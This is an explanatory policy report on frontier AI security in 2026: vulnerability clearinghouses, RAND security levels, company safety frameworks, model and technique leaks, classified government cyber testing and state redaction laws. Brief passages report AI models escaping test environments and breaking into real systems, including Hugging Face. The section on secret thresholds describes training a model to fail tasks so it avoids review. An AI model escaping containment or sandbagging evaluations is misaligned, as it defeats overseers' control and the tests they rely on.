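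The same order told the Treasury to form a voluntary clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and others. It would coordinate the search for flaws, confirm them, and help prioritise and distribute patches. The White House (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle. Reports arrive through VINCE, where software removes duplicates and ranks the rest. Carnegie Mellon's coordinators then handle disclosure. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) says that Gold Eagle supplements existing disclosure programmes.

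There is little evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. The White House announced that it had begun receiving and ranking flaws but gave no figures, and no public count of repairs appears to have followed. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted in late July that the government had not explained how companies could join or what confidentiality they would get. Wiley Rein warned in September that the 2015 law protecting companies that share cyber threat information was about to expire. Companies that submit an unpatched flaw also have reason to ask whether the NSA might use it against foreign systems.

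Security experts disagree about whether the clearinghouse is needed. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that private companies were already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA instead. Three private coordination projects had started within a few months. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling flaws, thought a clearinghouse could help if it checked reports before they reached overloaded maintainers. But she doubted that Carnegie Mellon's team had enough analysts, and warned that reports could wait weeks or months. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she added that the clearinghouse could prevent duplicate searches only among its own participants, and that a central office could not set the right order of repairs for hospitals, banks and federal agencies alike.

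Moussouris also warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a tempting target, since a thief could break into one database instead of a thousand companies. CISA's record gives some grounds for concern, because access keys to its Amazon cloud systems sat in a public online code repository for six months.

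## How AI companies scale their internal security to capability

An AI company's own computers are a more valuable target than a database of unpatched flaws, because they hold the model that found the flaws, the techniques used to build that model and unpublished test results. The leading companies have promised to protect these assets more closely as their models become more dangerous, but most of their promises concern the model weights.

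### RAND's five security levels

Companies usually describe this protection with a scale from RAND, an American policy research organisation. For its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them from leading AI companies. It grouped attackers by the people, time and money they could put into one operation. Each security level on the scale describes a system that would probably stop one of these groups and any weaker group.

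| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget, up to | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Prompt software updates, strong logins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | $10,000 | Weights only on restricted servers, regular security tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | $1 million | Few copies of the weights, tools that let staff use them without copying them, a programme to detect insiders |
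| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | $10 million | Weights encrypted even while in use, strict vetting of staff and suppliers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, physical limits on how fast data can leave |

The step from SL3 to SL4 is especially hard because the attacker is now a government, which can place an agent on the staff, tamper with equipment before delivery or intercept communications. Better software alone will not stop these attacks.

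### Which capabilities trigger which security

RAND did not say which models need which level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide that for themselves in published safety frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. The Google DeepMind entries come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework.

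| Company | Threshold | Security attached to it | Stated status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 protections | Reached, protections in place |
| Anthropic | A substitute for the scarce experts needed to make new weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3; about SL4 recommended for the industry | Not reached (2026 risk report) |
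| Anthropic | Automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research | Experimental security projects, comprehensive monitoring of AI development; about SL4 recommended for the industry | Reached, judging by expected models (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | High: makes existing routes to severe harm easier | Controls that meet the company's High standard | Reached, first in biology (2025) |
| OpenAI | Critical, for cyber: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance | Stronger safeguards than for High | Reached by Astra (September 2026) |
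| Google DeepMind | Serious help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks | About SL2 | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | Substantial acceleration of AI research, then its full automation | About SL3, then about SL4 | Not reached by Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) |

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's own label and does not correspond to RAND's SL3. Anthropic (2026) describes the controls it planned for this level. Researchers work with tools that do not expose the model's weights. Anyone who needs direct access to the weights must give a reason, use a hardware key and get a colleague's approval, and the access is temporary. Decoy weight files help reveal intruders.

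Anthropic says these measures protect it well against most attackers. In May 2025, however, it excluded sophisticated insiders, and all insiders working for a state, from the standard. It argued that few employees could steal a model, whereas a jailbreak (a trick that bypasses a model's safeguards) could give many users dangerous biological help.

Anthropic has also changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold once covered a model that could "significantly help" the people making them, but since May 2026 the model must be able to substitute for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic concedes in its risk report that its models may give such people significant help but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the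 threat that worried it. That may be right, but under the old wording the company might have had to say that its models met the threshold.

Anthropic made a bigger change to its policy in February 2026. Until then, it had committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and includes SL4 only in the recommendations. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

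On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing with American financial regulators that it had met its threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). A company meets this threshold if it sees or expects AI progress at double the normal speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Anthropic based its decision on future models and did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models already had.

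Anthropic's policy recommends security of roughly SL4 for a company in its position but does not commit the company to reaching it. The strongest measures still seem far off. In May, Anthropic wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, that it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype of how its main work would run under extreme security, mostly to measure how much productivity it would lose, and had given physical security less attention. Its broad programme to harden its internal systems is due to finish in July 2027.

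A company can also delay or restrict a model until its security catches up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's release by six weeks and limited employees' use of it while it improved the safeguards, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to stop developing any model at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate security controls. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model at that level and needed stronger safeguards. The new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company protects a model first during research in sealed environments, then during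 monitored use by staff, and finally at public release.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels most directly, but it adopts the principle behind each level rather than RAND's list of measures. It too presents the levels as recommendations for the industry.

Outsiders can't easily verify any of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them, which makes it hard to judge later whether they kept their promises. The scores measure companies' written commitments rather than their practices, and they predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million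 for each violation of its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to secure them. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice published in July 2025, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Stelling and colleagues note that signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria.

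Under the code, a company sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it means to stop. The goal must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state, and it must take account of what the company's models can do now and will soon be able to do. State hackers count only if the company expects them. The code then lists measures that the company must adopt or match with equally effective ones:

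- keep a register of every device that holds the weights;
- encrypt stored copies;
- restrict and monitor the software that can reach the weights;
- check the backgrounds of people who have access;
- prevent a model from copying itself out;
- have outsiders test the defences.

A company can phase in these security measures as its models become more capable. Models less capable than one anyone can already download are exempt, which is sensible because a thief would gain nothing by stealing them.

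The code requires more safeguards against insiders than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does, but it mainly addresses theft or unauthorised use of the model. An employee could describe an unpublished training method over dinner without taking any weights or triggering an alarm.

### Why information is harder to protect than weights

Model weights are easier to guard than training techniques, partly because they are so large. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and sending out a single terabyte at one megabyte a second takes more than 11 days, which gives a monitoring system time to detect the transfer. A description of a training technique might fit on one page, which an engineer could send in a fraction of a second or memorize.

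Also, fewer people need the weights, because most employees can work with a model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it. But researchers and engineers have to know how the model is built to improve it.

A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), deals with this harder problem. It studies the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. It reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that needed $100 million of computing would need $12.5 million two years later to reach the same performance, if the price of computing stayed the same.

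Stealing one company's secrets would save a rival less than seven eighths of its costs, because researchers published many of the improvements of those years and rivals could use them for free. A stolen technique helps a rival only until it would have discovered the technique itself. If a rival steals a set of techniques it would otherwise have discovered eight months later, the theft roughly halves its computing needs for those eight months. That would still be worth a great deal to a company spending billions, and more to a country that cannot buy enough chips.

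Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways such knowledge could leak. It is in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and someone can pick it up from a conversation or a glance at a screen. The experts they consulted thought even weak attackers could easily exploit people and sloppy procedures. Employees who talk too freely at conferences or parties are a major risk that no technical control can fully address.

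Test results are even easier to pass on, because a score is a single number. A company can prevent a score from leaking by publishing it, but it cannot safely publish an unpatched flaw or a powerful method of eliciting dangerous capabilities. An employee could explain either of these in a few minutes.

### How companies have lost models and secrets

The best-known leaks of model weights involved no sophisticated attack. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive blamed an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer. RAND counts LLaMA, and arguably the Mistral model, as cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Both companies had given outsiders the weights, so stronger defences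 around their own servers would not have prevented the leaks.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. The defences around the model weights may have been adequate, but staff had discussed valuable ideas on a system with weaker protection.

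A more recent case at Anthropic falls between the two kinds. The Next Web reports that contractors at one of Anthropic's suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the credential a program uses to access a model, and used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. They took no weights, but they could use a model that the company had withheld from the public. Anyone with such a key can also learn what a model can do by prompting it.

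### Dividing up what people know

The main defence Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people or machines hold all of it. Their five insight security levels match RAND's five classes of attacker and add to the protections for weights.

At levels 1 and 2, a company follows ordinary good security practice at little cost. At level 3, it labels its data by sensitivity, separates its networks, checks its suppliers and runs a programme to detect insider threats. Most large companies could probably do this without changing how they work. At levels 4 and 5, researchers would work in isolated rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping, pass government-style vetting and accept limits on their travel and communications. A company might need government help with some of this.

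RAND does not say which level a company should choose. A company may reasonably choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its techniques. Unlike Pistillo and Stix's zones, RAND's levels are based on the attacker, which makes them better suited to capability information.

One easy precaution is to agree in advance on what staff may say about an unreleased model, so that an employee at a conference does not have to work out on the spot how much a remark would reveal.

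### Secret, private and public at Conjecture

Conjecture, a London AI company, published an early set of internal tiers for sharing information in 2022. It was less worried about theft than about fueling a race to build more capable AI. It expected that its safety researchers would sometimes discover ways to make AI more capable, and it did not want those discoveries to spread. It therefore labeled every project secret, private or public. Staff could share secret information only with named individuals, private information with a looser group, and public information with anyone.

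Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* makes need-to-know access the default. Employees may disclose that they work on something secret, but nothing more. If someone asks them directly, they should admit that a policy prevents them from answering. Each secret or private project has a document listing everyone who knows about it. A coordinator, at first the chief executive, has access to everything. Conjecture recognised that the lists were a small security risk, but they would help to trace a leak.

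Under Conjecture's policy, all of a project's members and the coordinator must agree before it moves from secret to private. Before publication, all the members must agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must approve. A single reluctant colleague can block either change, so it is easier to keep a secret than to release one. American classification, on paper, favors release by setting an expiry date on every secret. Conjecture's policy is still on its website, and the labels are simple enough for a small company to use without a security department.

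### Anthropic's internal reports, narrowed and widened

Anthropic's tiers have changed several times. Its October 2024 policy introduced capability reports, which set out the evidence on whether a model had crossed a threshold. Ordinary staff got summaries without the highly sensitive material, and a smaller group got a fuller version. The company also planned several clearance levels for employees, with separate compartments for its training techniques.

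Anthropic left some text out of the public version of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) but made the full report available to technical employees broadly. The February 2026 rewrite replaced capability reports with risk reports, which cover all of Anthropic's publicly released models and some internal ones. By that spring, all staff with regular clearance could read the risk reports in full.

That openness lasted only a few months. Since July the policy has guaranteed the full report to at least 200 employees, while the rest of the regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. This restores the two tiers of readers used for the 2024 capability reports, which have since been discontinued. Anthropic explained that some information was both important to its judgement of the risk and too sensitive to share with a fast-growing workforce.

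### What compartments cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict more with productivity when companies protect techniques than when they protect weights. A company can restrict access to weights without much affecting daily work, but protecting techniques means limiting who talks to whom. Szilard complained that such limits hindered the wartime bomb project. Anthropic built its high-security prototype largely to measure the lost productivity, though it gives no figure in its public roadmap.

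Compartmentalization may hinder safety researchers more than most other staff. Someone investigating why a model deceives its testers may need to know how the company trained it, and a compartment would hide that information. The company could clear that person, but it cannot know in advance which colleague will notice the problem. Giving safety researchers access to training records by default, and logging what they read, would weaken security somewhat but would probably be worth it.

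Compartments also weaken scrutiny by staff. Anthropic relies partly on employees to object if a public risk report leaves out something important. An employee who sees only the redacted internal version cannot tell whether the missing passage matters. The policy requires at least 200 readers, which is plenty to catch a mistake if they include people from outside the teams that build the models, but it sets no rule for choosing them. As the company grows, a smaller share of the staff could satisfy the minimum.

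Outsiders cannot easily obtain the information that companies withhold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Monitoring might replace some compartments, because a company can let more employees read sensitive reports if they know it records what they open. Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. Such behaviour by AI systems is now a practical concern. Johnson reports that models from several companies escaped their internal test environments in the summer of 2026, and that some broke into real systems.

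To a monitoring system, an employee who copies a document to show a regulator looks much like one who copies it to sell. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of possible breaches of its policy and promises to protect the people who make them. That promise reassures staff less if they suspect that the monitoring system could identify them.

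## The classified US government tests of frontier models

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, classified the US government's tests of AI models' hacking skill and gave the director of the NSA the power to decide which models need special handling. Officials then wrote rules for how companies take part and declined to publish them.

### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to build the scheme. They had to consult several other offices, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the testing centre CAISI. The White House text does not mention CAISI.

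The agencies had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of AI models, and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA director decides which models qualify after consulting the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The order gives developers no way to appeal and does not call for benchmarks for other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

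The government can classify these tests because it runs them. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A company that received a classified assessment of its own model could show it only to employees with clearances, who might not include the engineers best able to fix any problems it described.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can do three things:

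1. ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
3. help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release, which may come later. Suppose a company plans to give a model to its partners on 15 February and to the public on 1 March. To allow the full 30 days, it would have to hand the model over on 16 January, 44 days before the public launch.

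The order subjects the government's access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves the details to the framework. The terms on use could determine whether the NSA may use a borrowed model to find flaws for its own spying.

Section 3 also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing an AI model. Officials keep any powers they have under other laws, and the order creates no right that a company could enforce in court. The White House said in a social media post quoted by PBS News that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but worried that it was vague about how the NSA would choose models.

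The scheme slightly resembles Pistillo and Stix's proposal because both combine a danger threshold with classified results. But the order's threshold determines who may use a model and when, and the testing process is classified even if the model turns out to be weak.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI had begun to lose its public role before the order. In May it announced new agreements to test frontier models, but the web page announcing them disappeared within days. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) quotes an unnamed source as saying that staff had to take the page down and got no explanation. A second unnamed source described a struggle over whether testing belonged in the civilian Commerce Department or with the national security agencies.

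After the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until the agencies had carried out the order, according to *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) on The Standing, a site that tracks government actions. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Companies would continue to submit models, but the public would see few of the results.

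The halt drew attention in Congress. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), sent in June, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had reined in the testing unit. It also cited one of CAISI's last public evaluations, published on 1 May, of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. A general halt gives up useful evaluations like this one. DeepSeek's model is open, so a hostile state can test it without CAISI's help, but a small American company deciding whether to use it may not have the staff to test it. The case for secrecy is much stronger for an unreleased model that outsiders cannot examine.

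By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News, reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to unnamed sources. If this is true, the change matters more because the results are secret. Nobody outside government can check the methods and conclusions of an unpublished evaluation for signs of political pressure, as they could with a published one.

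### The June limits on who could use new models

The government's most forceful action of 2026 restricted access to models rather than hiding information about them. In June, a Commerce Department directive barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access to both models in response, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

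The suspension was short, and Mythos 5 was available again on a limited basis by 29 June, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In a letter seen by Axios, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government placed the models under export controls, then worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security before making them available.

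Officials could use export controls to restrict Anthropic's model as a product, even though they could not classify what the company had learned from testing it. The order's bar on licensing did not prevent this, because the controls did not depend on section 3.

An access restriction of this kind also leaves researchers free to discuss what a model can do. However, nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. The directive excluded security staff at a British hospital but allowed American criminals to use the models until Anthropic suspended access for everyone.

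The national cyber director's office and the White House science office requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6 while they built the testing framework, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* described a release limited to government-approved users. OpenAI agreed, though Sam Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model". GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July. On 21 July Google said it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

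The interventions divided Trump's supporters. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, warned that restricting access to the best American models jeopardized the strategy of winning a global AI race. But he also blamed Anthropic for the scrutiny. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* quotes his complaint that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". A company that expects to be blamed for a warning has a reason to say less the next time its tests find something dangerous.

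Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy", in which officials intervened case by case without clear rules. The framework due in August was supposed to set such rules.

### The framework nobody could read

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with a group of companies that also included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Three unnamed sources then said the administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

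*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, but the framework was neither classified nor public. The White House official did not dispute the distinction, and told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". An agency doesn't have to publish every unclassified document, but rules are usually kept unclassified so that the people who must follow them can read them, and here those people needed an invitation to do so.

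Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from anonymous people who attended the briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Various officials, rather than a single office, would conduct the review.

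A source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) confirmed that the key terms were undefined. The article also relied partly on Axios, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Neither account makes clear whose employees "would be limited from accessing models" during the review, as Axios put it. Nolan took the phrase to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict how a company uses its own unreleased model, which goes well beyond lending a copy to the government.

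Officials reportedly asked companies for models as close to launch as possible. Testing this late makes the results more accurate, because further training can change what an early version can do. It also gives less warning than Pistillo and Stix wanted, because a government that first tests a nearly finished model has at most a few weeks to prepare before launch.

The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. This is an odd gap in a scheme for early review, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if testers find a problem but cannot recall an open model that people have downloaded. Officials may have judged that the Chinese companies behind many of the leading open models would never volunteer for an NSA test. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* later reported that the administration was considering extending the framework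 to open models.

The choice of trusted partners was just as unclear. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described widespread uncertainty about how companies join the list. Axios' sources did not know whether any foreign government could qualify. The September request that Anthropic and OpenAI withhold new models from British testers suggests even a close ally had to wait.

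### The lawsuit and the withheld records

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, filed a freedom-of-information request on 7 August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) explained the group's concern that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release their products and which customers could use them, while Congress and outside experts had no way to check its decisions. Protect Democracy also argued that the administration had used its regulatory power to favour some companies and had retaliated against AI companies that limited how their technology could be used. The group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that takes effect before a case is decided.

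The government replied within two weeks with 132 pages of records. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, was astonished by how quickly it replied, but not by what the records contained. He subtitled his article *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) "Very partly", which suggests he thought little of the framework had been disclosed.

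On 15 September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority for the two programmes. On 30 October the national cyber director's office answered for all four defendants and refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. The government did provide an index describing each record, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised it.

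| Withheld records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cyber information; privilege |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential commercial information |

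"Privilege" here covers presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. The index lists nothing described as terms for joining Gold Eagle.

The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, so the government's position in October is hard to reconcile with what the White House official implied in August. The August remark may have been imprecise, or officials may have classified the framework in the meantime. Executive Order 13526 lets them classify a document after someone has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part personally or directs it. The letter to Protect Democracy warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", but this doesn't settle the matter because the phrase is not the wording for any of the three American classification levels.

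The 2015 law is also an awkward basis for withholding the framework. It mainly protects cyber threat information that companies share with the government, but officials wrote the framework.

The government refused to release any pages, but it did reveal that the messages naming trusted partners begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore approving who could use new models before they had finished the rules for doing so. The government cited only a draft executive order, dated nine days before Trump signed the final version, as the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. That fits Protect Democracy's complaint that the scheme has no basis in legislation, although a voluntary programme needs less legal authority than a compulsory one. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal by early November.

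### Reasons for secrecy, and how far they reach

A secret benchmark stays useful for longer because its answers are less likely to end up in a model's training data. The tasks may also be dangerous, particularly if the NSA built them from real weaknesses in government networks. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the secrecy may be partly unavoidable for such tests.

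Hiding the threshold also makes it harder to game. Suppose a model becomes covered when it completes 50 of 100 tasks. A developer who knew this, and whose model completed 52, could train it to fail three of them and avoid the review. This risk is small as long as the scheme is really voluntary, because the developer can decline the review anyway. The risk is greater if companies feel that they cannot refuse.

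A published threshold could also show foreign governments what level of attack the NSA considers alarming, and perhaps what American defences can withstand. A list of covered models would show spies which ones to steal. But the companies already disclose much of this information. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level, so keeping the government's designation of such a model secret would hide very little.

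None of these reasons applies to a document that tells companies how to submit a model, how long a review takes and who conducts it. Defenders of the secrecy told The Daily Signal that the framework was still evolving, but agencies often publish rules that they later revise. The argument for hiding the trusted partners' names is stronger, because anyone with early access to a powerful model is an attractive target for thieves. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing had a similar fear.

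### Who bears the cost

Developers need to know months ahead whether a model will be covered, since a review could delay its launch. The framework lets them ask, but a company that has not seen it may not know what that involves. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry fears that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for reviews because they knew too little about them. If that happens, the secrecy will weaken the programme it is meant to protect. Officials had told the companies of plans for a public event later that month to promote the framework.

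Smaller companies also worry about losing customers. Open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Some of them told Nolan that buyers might come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

The exclusion could also help companies that are trying to catch up, because they would avoid a delay of up to 30 days. Closed models recently led open-weight ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, and a month's delay for the leaders would cut that lead by between a seventh and a quarter. Axios' sources said many companies with less advanced models would probably not be covered anyway. It is therefore uncertain whether smaller companies lose overall, but the large ones can at least plan for the rules, because they have read them and three commented on a draft.

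The public cannot tell whether the tests work or whether officials apply them fairly. This became more pressing after July, when OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also matters because the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, one of the main companies it was reviewing. An official who delayed a model for political reasons could give the same explanation as one who had found a real danger, and outsiders would have no evidence to tell the two officials apart.

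Critics from across the political spectrum raised these objections. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Semafor reported that in September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to release the framework. R Street and the consumer group Public Citizen, which seldom agree about regulation, both signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

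### Publishing the rules without the tests

Some critics accept that part of the scheme may need to stay secret. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The coalition similarly asked for "the parameters of the process" for reviewing models. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, went further, arguing that oversight of frontier AI belongs where it "can be seen and questioned". She co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put this oversight under a civilian-led federal framework.

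The government could publish rules describing the kinds of skill it tests, the deadline for a decision, the limits on what the NSA may do with a borrowed model and the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner. None of this would reveal a test question. The government could also report how many models it has reviewed and how many it has asked companies to delay, without naming them.

Protect Democracy's lawsuit could lead to this kind of division. American law requires agencies to release any part of a document that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government says none of the 60 pages contains such a part. A judge can read the seven-page framework in private and decide whether that is true.

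Publishing the rules would help companies plan, but it would not let anyone check the test results. Outside experts with clearances could check some of them, though they could not tell the public everything they found. The government could also release old tests once they were no longer useful to an attacker. For example, it could declassify a set of hacking tasks built from flaws that have since been patched when an open-weight model that can complete them is released. At the recent pace, that could happen within a year of the first closed model passing the test, long before the end of the 10 years that classification lasts by default.

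## Redaction in published safety reports and outside evaluations

Three American states have passed laws that require AI companies to publish safety documents about their most capable models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three let companies redact sensitive passages, so what the public learns about a dangerous capability depends on which reasons for redaction the laws permit and whether anyone outside the company reads the full text.

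### What the state laws let companies cut

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The Act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets, the company's own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years. It does not have to show that text to anyone, although the state's attorney general could seek it in a lawsuit.

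These duties have a gap, because the Act requires only summaries of the risk assessments. If a company leaves a fact out of the summary, that doesn't count as a redaction, so the company doesn't have to explain it. The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives some information that the public does not. Large developers send it regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All developers of frontier models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so the state may never learn of other thefts. These reports are exempt from the state's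 public records law, and only staff with a specific need to know may read the summaries of internal use. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals each year. Few companies are large enough for the Act's main duties to apply, so the totals may have to be vague to avoid revealing which company had an incident.

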